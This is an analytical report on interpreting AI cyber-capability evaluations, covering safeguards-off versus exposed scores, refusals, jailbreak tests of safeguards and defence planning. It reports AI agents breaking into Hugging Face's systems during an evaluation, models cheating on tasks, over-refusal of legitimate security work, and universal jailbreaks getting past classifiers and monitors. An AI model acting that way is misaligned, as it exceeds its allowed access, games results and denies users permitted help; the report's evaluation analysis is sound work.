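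OpenAI's browser test shows how a tester can correct this kind of mistake. Astra's first working exploit, which took 29 hours, ran against a build that lacked some of the protections in the public version. OpenAI's experts discovered this only afterwards and asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. Without the second run, readers could not have known whether the result applied to the browser people use.

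### Why the errors do not cancel

Errors in opposite directions cancel only if they are the same size, and there is no reason to expect that. They also tend to affect different tasks. A small budget cuts off the longest attacks, training data helps most with old and well-known flaws, and refusals may fall on the most harmful requests. If a model lost five points on long attacks and gained five on old flaws, its total would be right, but readers would underestimate the risk of a long attack.

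Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks once each, with the classifiers off, and scores 50%. The transcripts show that it cheated on 5 of the tasks it solved and that 10 of its 50 failures were refusals. That leaves 45 proper successes, 40 ordinary failures and 15 tasks whose outcomes provide little evidence of the model's ability.

| How the tester treats the doubtful tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Cheating counts as success, refusal as failure (the published score) | 50% |
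| Both count as failures | 45% |
| Cheating counts as failure, refusal as success | 55% |
| Both count as successes | 60% |
| Leave out all 15 tasks | 53% |

If the model could not have solved the five tasks it cheated on properly, its underlying capability on this set is between 45% and 55%, depending on how many of the refused tasks it could have solved. But it may have been able to solve some or all of those five without cheating, which raises the upper limit to 60%. The published 50% is correct only if the model could have solved exactly 5 of the 15 tasks it cheated on or refused.

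The tester can narrow this range by closing the shortcut, repeating the five cheated tasks, and giving the ten refused tasks to a version of the model that does not refuse. Chance adds further uncertainty because, with only 100 tasks, the usual 95% intervals around the two ends of the range together run from about 36% to 69%. The token budget could also change the result. If each doubling adds 5.4 points, as in AISI's illustration, twice the tokens would add slightly more than the five points from the cheated tasks.

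### Floors and ceilings

Testers often describe their results as a floor, meaning that the model can do at least this much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) supports this view by arguing that completing a task conclusively establishes a system's ability to do it. The argument works for a single success that the tester has checked, but less well for a percentage, which can be too high because of cheating, memorized answers or a lucky set of runs. The paper also warns that success in one setting may not carry over to another.

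The errors that push scores upward do little to weaken AISI's conclusion that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks without human help once it has access to them. The test had no defenders, but the claim covers only weakly defended networks. Cheating is unlikely to explain the result, since AISI reviews its transcripts. The model is also unlikely to have memorised the solution, because AISI built the range itself. AISI has since published a detailed description of the range, which later models could have seen in training.

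AISI's description of the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling" holds only under the conditions of that test, in which the agents were already inside the network and no security team was watching. Tighter defences could push the success rate well below what AISI measured.

OpenAI claims more broadly that its evaluations represent a lower bound on potential capabilities, because better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more. That is a good reason to think a score may be too low, but a score may also be too high. OpenAI's own warning about ExploitBench is a counterexample to its claim, because a score inflated by memory is not a lower bound on the model's ability to exploit unfamiliar flaws.

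A safeguards-off score may also understate a model's ability, because any failure may be due to a refusal, a small token budget or a poor scaffold. AISI is trying to make failures more informative by working out minimum budgets, beyond which extra tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. A model that still fails with such a budget is more likely to lack the ability.

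## Which figure should guide release, defence and comparison

### Releasing a model

Developers' risk frameworks start from underlying capability and consider safeguards afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes this order for the members of the forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers often test a model's cyber ability before applying any safety measures, to find its maximum, again with safeguards in place, to find how much these reduce it, and once more close to deployment, because late training can change the model.

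The thresholds in these frameworks, like OpenAI's definition of Critical, describe a model's ability. A model crosses Meta's first cyber threshold if it can automatically compromise a company-sized network that follows best practice. Neither definition mentions safeguards, so OpenAI cannot bring a model below Critical by adding a better filter.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in July 2026. To rule out a Critical rating, OpenAI had the model search widely used, hardened software for flaws, in runs that could last several days. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol found credible memory flaws and in some cases could read or alter a target's memory, but never built a complete working exploit.

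By contrast, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra after several days of internal tests in early August. It gave Astra that rating on 1 September. The evidence included the browser exploit and an attack on a hardened operating system, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws and went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

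Safeguards left on during testing matter more when a developer concludes that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI notes that the benchmark results it published with Astra's rating came from Daybreak Blue access, under which the model can still refuse. Astra reached the threshold, so refusals could only have hidden further ability. Sol was rated below it, so a refusal could have hidden the one exploit that would have changed the rating. OpenAI plausibly attributes Sol's failures to poor judgement about which leads to pursue, but a count of its refusals would have made the conclusion more convincing.

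OpenAI can still release a model rated Critical, but the safeguards must meet a higher standard. OpenAI assesses them in a separate internal report. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation based on that report, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then judged them sufficient and released the model on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating.

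#### The case for deciding on underlying capability

Exposed capability stays low only as long as the safeguards work. In every round of its tests on GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, AISI found universal jailbreaks, often within hours. Some let the model do long tasks such as developing exploits, apparently with no loss of skill. AISI had help that a real attacker would lack, including access to the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor and the exact wording of its policy. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

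Stolen weights would run without OpenAI's classifiers, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that further training can undo a model's refusals. Vetted users are also a risk, because people can fake credentials and approved organisations can have malicious employees.

A model can also do damage before any customer has access to it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented this, which implies they were not active during the evaluation. A score from the public API would not have indicated that risk. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even when only its own staff use it.

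#### The case for deciding on exposed capability

Most users never get the unrestricted model, so its score overstates what they could do with the released product. A rule based only on underlying capability would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as equally dangerous to sell because they have the same weights. It would also give developers no credit for building better safeguards.

Strict safeguards also hinder defenders. OpenAI measured how often its models complete several kinds of security request with standard access and with Daybreak Blue. A proof-of-concept exploit is code that shows a flaw is real, which helps defenders decide what to fix first.

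| Type of request | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced attack requests | 1.5% | 2.0% | – | 3.5% |

Daybreak Blue hardly changes how often Sol completes the advanced requests, but it raises the completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits by 85 percentage points. The safeguards it removes account for nearly all of the help lost on those exploits. OpenAI acknowledged before Astra's launch that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intends.

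#### Replies and what they imply

Supporters of the underlying figure can reply that an ordinary user's score is a poor guide to what an attacker with a good jailbreak can get from the model. Supporters of the exposed figure can answer that a developer can block a jailbreak soon after learning of it, and OpenAI has a team on call at all hours to do so. But nobody can recall stolen weights, so that answer doesn't apply to them.

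The safeguards-off score and the ordinary public score are therefore useful for different parts of the decision. Underlying capability indicates how much harm could follow if the safeguards failed, and so how strong they need to be. Whether they are strong enough depends on what a determined attacker can still get the model to do. Neither score measures this, so safeguard strength needs its own test.

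### Testing the safeguards

OpenAI's best-known figure for safeguard strength is that Astra refused 91.5% of its cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for Sol. The 95% intervals are 88% to 94% and 54% to 64%, so chance does not explain the difference, but the test's design favours Astra. OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts with instructions to jailbreak its earlier models, and says lower scores for those models are to be expected. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model not used in training. An attacker that adapted to Astra might still succeed more often.

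The probability that somebody misuses Astra can't be read from the remaining 8.5% alone, because it also depends on how many people try, how often they try and whether the help they get is useful. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But OpenAI ran the test without its production classifiers, which would stop some of the prompts that the model answers.

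Multiplying the two layers' failure rates does not reliably show how many attacks get through both. OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of the risky cyber cases in a deliberately difficult set, so it missed 19.4%. Multiplying that by Astra's 8.5% would put the share of attacks that get through both layers at about 1.6%. But the figures come from different prompts and models, and a prompt that gets past the model may be more likely than average to get past the monitor too.

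A refusal rate can also rise because a model has become less helpful in general. GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest GPT-6 model, refused 87.5% of the same cyber prompts, compared with 79.8% for the stronger GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. A jailbreak refusal rate is therefore easier to interpret alongside a completion rate for legitimate work.

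A more informative test measures how much usable capability an attacker gets. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol by applying the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found and running CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws.

| Condition | CyberGym success rate |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, no blocking | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards as first tested | 10.0% |
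| Jailbreak, after further changes to the safeguards | 0% |

The second row shows that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill, so the fall to 10% and then to 0% came from the safeguards. The 0% applies only to this attack, which OpenAI already knew about when it made the changes. AISI has found other universal jailbreaks, so a result on one attack is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would block others.

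When four private organisations tried to jailbreak Astra, OpenAI told them which safeguards had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that both got past the policy and preserved enough of the model's ability to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and it added protections against them. These results are encouraging, but it would be more useful to know how many hours each team spent, because an attacker with more time may succeed.

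### Planning defences

The NCSC based its December 2026 advice on the safeguards-off result from Zero Energy. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He expects open-weight models with cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's to become available during 2027.

Haigh cited AISI's finding that open models trail closed ones by four to six months. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so with that lag a comparable open model would arrive between January and March 2027. Haigh's wider range is sensible because AISI has cautioned that open models may not match the latest large jumps in capability as quickly.

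This forecast is the main reason to plan from underlying capability. Astra's public API score would be a poor guide to the threat from a comparable open-weight model, even if the API's safeguards never failed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who already have access to the best closed models. An organisation that waits for public API scores to rise may lose most of that time.

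Haigh's advice is mostly conventional:

- Reduce exposure to the internet, and keep a record of what remains exposed and who owns it.
- Install security updates within hours instead of days.
- Monitor continuously for break-ins, and plan how to isolate and recover systems.
- Replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor.
- Use passkeys where possible and multi-factor authentication elsewhere, protect administrator accounts and keep tested backups.

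These measures also help against human attackers, so they are worth taking even if open models arrive later than Haigh expects. The advice on updates fits OpenAI's operating-system test. If Astra can find and exploit an unknown flaw within 12 hours, a comparable model would probably need no longer to exploit a flaw that a published update has just revealed.

An organisation still has to adjust the Zero Energy result for its own defences, especially if it has a security team, which the range lacked.

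Exposed capability matters for defence planning too, because it determines what help defenders can get. A security team can expect Astra to complete very few requests for proof-of-concept exploits on standard access, and about nine in ten with Daybreak Blue. A team that plans around the safeguards-off benchmark scores may find that it cannot get the work done with its own account.

### Comparing published scores

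Someone choosing a model for their own use needs its exposed capability under the access they will have, while someone ranking models by skill needs underlying capability. Either way, scores are comparable only if the testers worked under similar conditions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers have no standard way of eliciting a model's best performance, which makes their results hard to compare, and safeguards add further differences. A tester should disclose at least six things besides the benchmark version and scoring rule.

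| Disclosure | How much it can matter |
|---|---|
| Access tier | Astra completes 2.4% of proof-of-concept requests on standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue |
| Classifier state | GPT-5.5 solved 120 ExploitGym tasks with filters off and none with them on |
| Fallback setting | Fable 5 should score about 78% on CyberGym with fallback, but possibly close to zero without it |
| Checkpoint | One version of Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower, while a later one did so in 3 of 10 runs |
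| Budget | Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens |
| Treatment of blocks | Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond with fallback answers counted, and 56% with refusals counted as failures |

OpenAI's ExploitGym results meet some of these requirements. In July, OpenAI published results for GPT-5.6 Sol with time limits of two and six hours. In September, it compared Sol with Astra under a token limit and no time limit, using a newer version of the benchmark. It described these differences, so readers can tell that the July and September scores are not directly comparable. Within each set, OpenAI plotted success against output tokens, so readers can compare models fairly at the same token budget. Its descriptions of the benchmark do not explain how it counted refusals.

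Irregular's FrontierCyber results for Sol are harder to compare. OpenAI reported in July that Sol had solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%), and in September that what appears to be the same model had solved 34 of 226 (15%). On the Hard challenges, the rate rose from 4 of 67 (6%) to 17%. Neither report gives the classifier state, the fallback setting, the budget or the treatment of blocks for these tests. The checkpoint is also uncertain, because OpenAI says its figures for older models may come from later versions.

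The set of challenges also changed, because Irregular could run some of them only when certain devices were available. Chance could explain the rest, since a gap this large between two independent samples would arise about 9% of the time. Sol is unlikely to have improved in general, because its average on Irregular's CyScenarioBench barely moved (28% in July and 27% in September) and its scores on the short Atomic tasks fell slightly.

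Astra scored 86 out of 226, or 38%, which is 2.5 times Sol's September rate and 3.9 times its July rate. The smaller ratio is the better estimate of Astra's advantage because Irregular reported both models' September scores on the same number of challenges.
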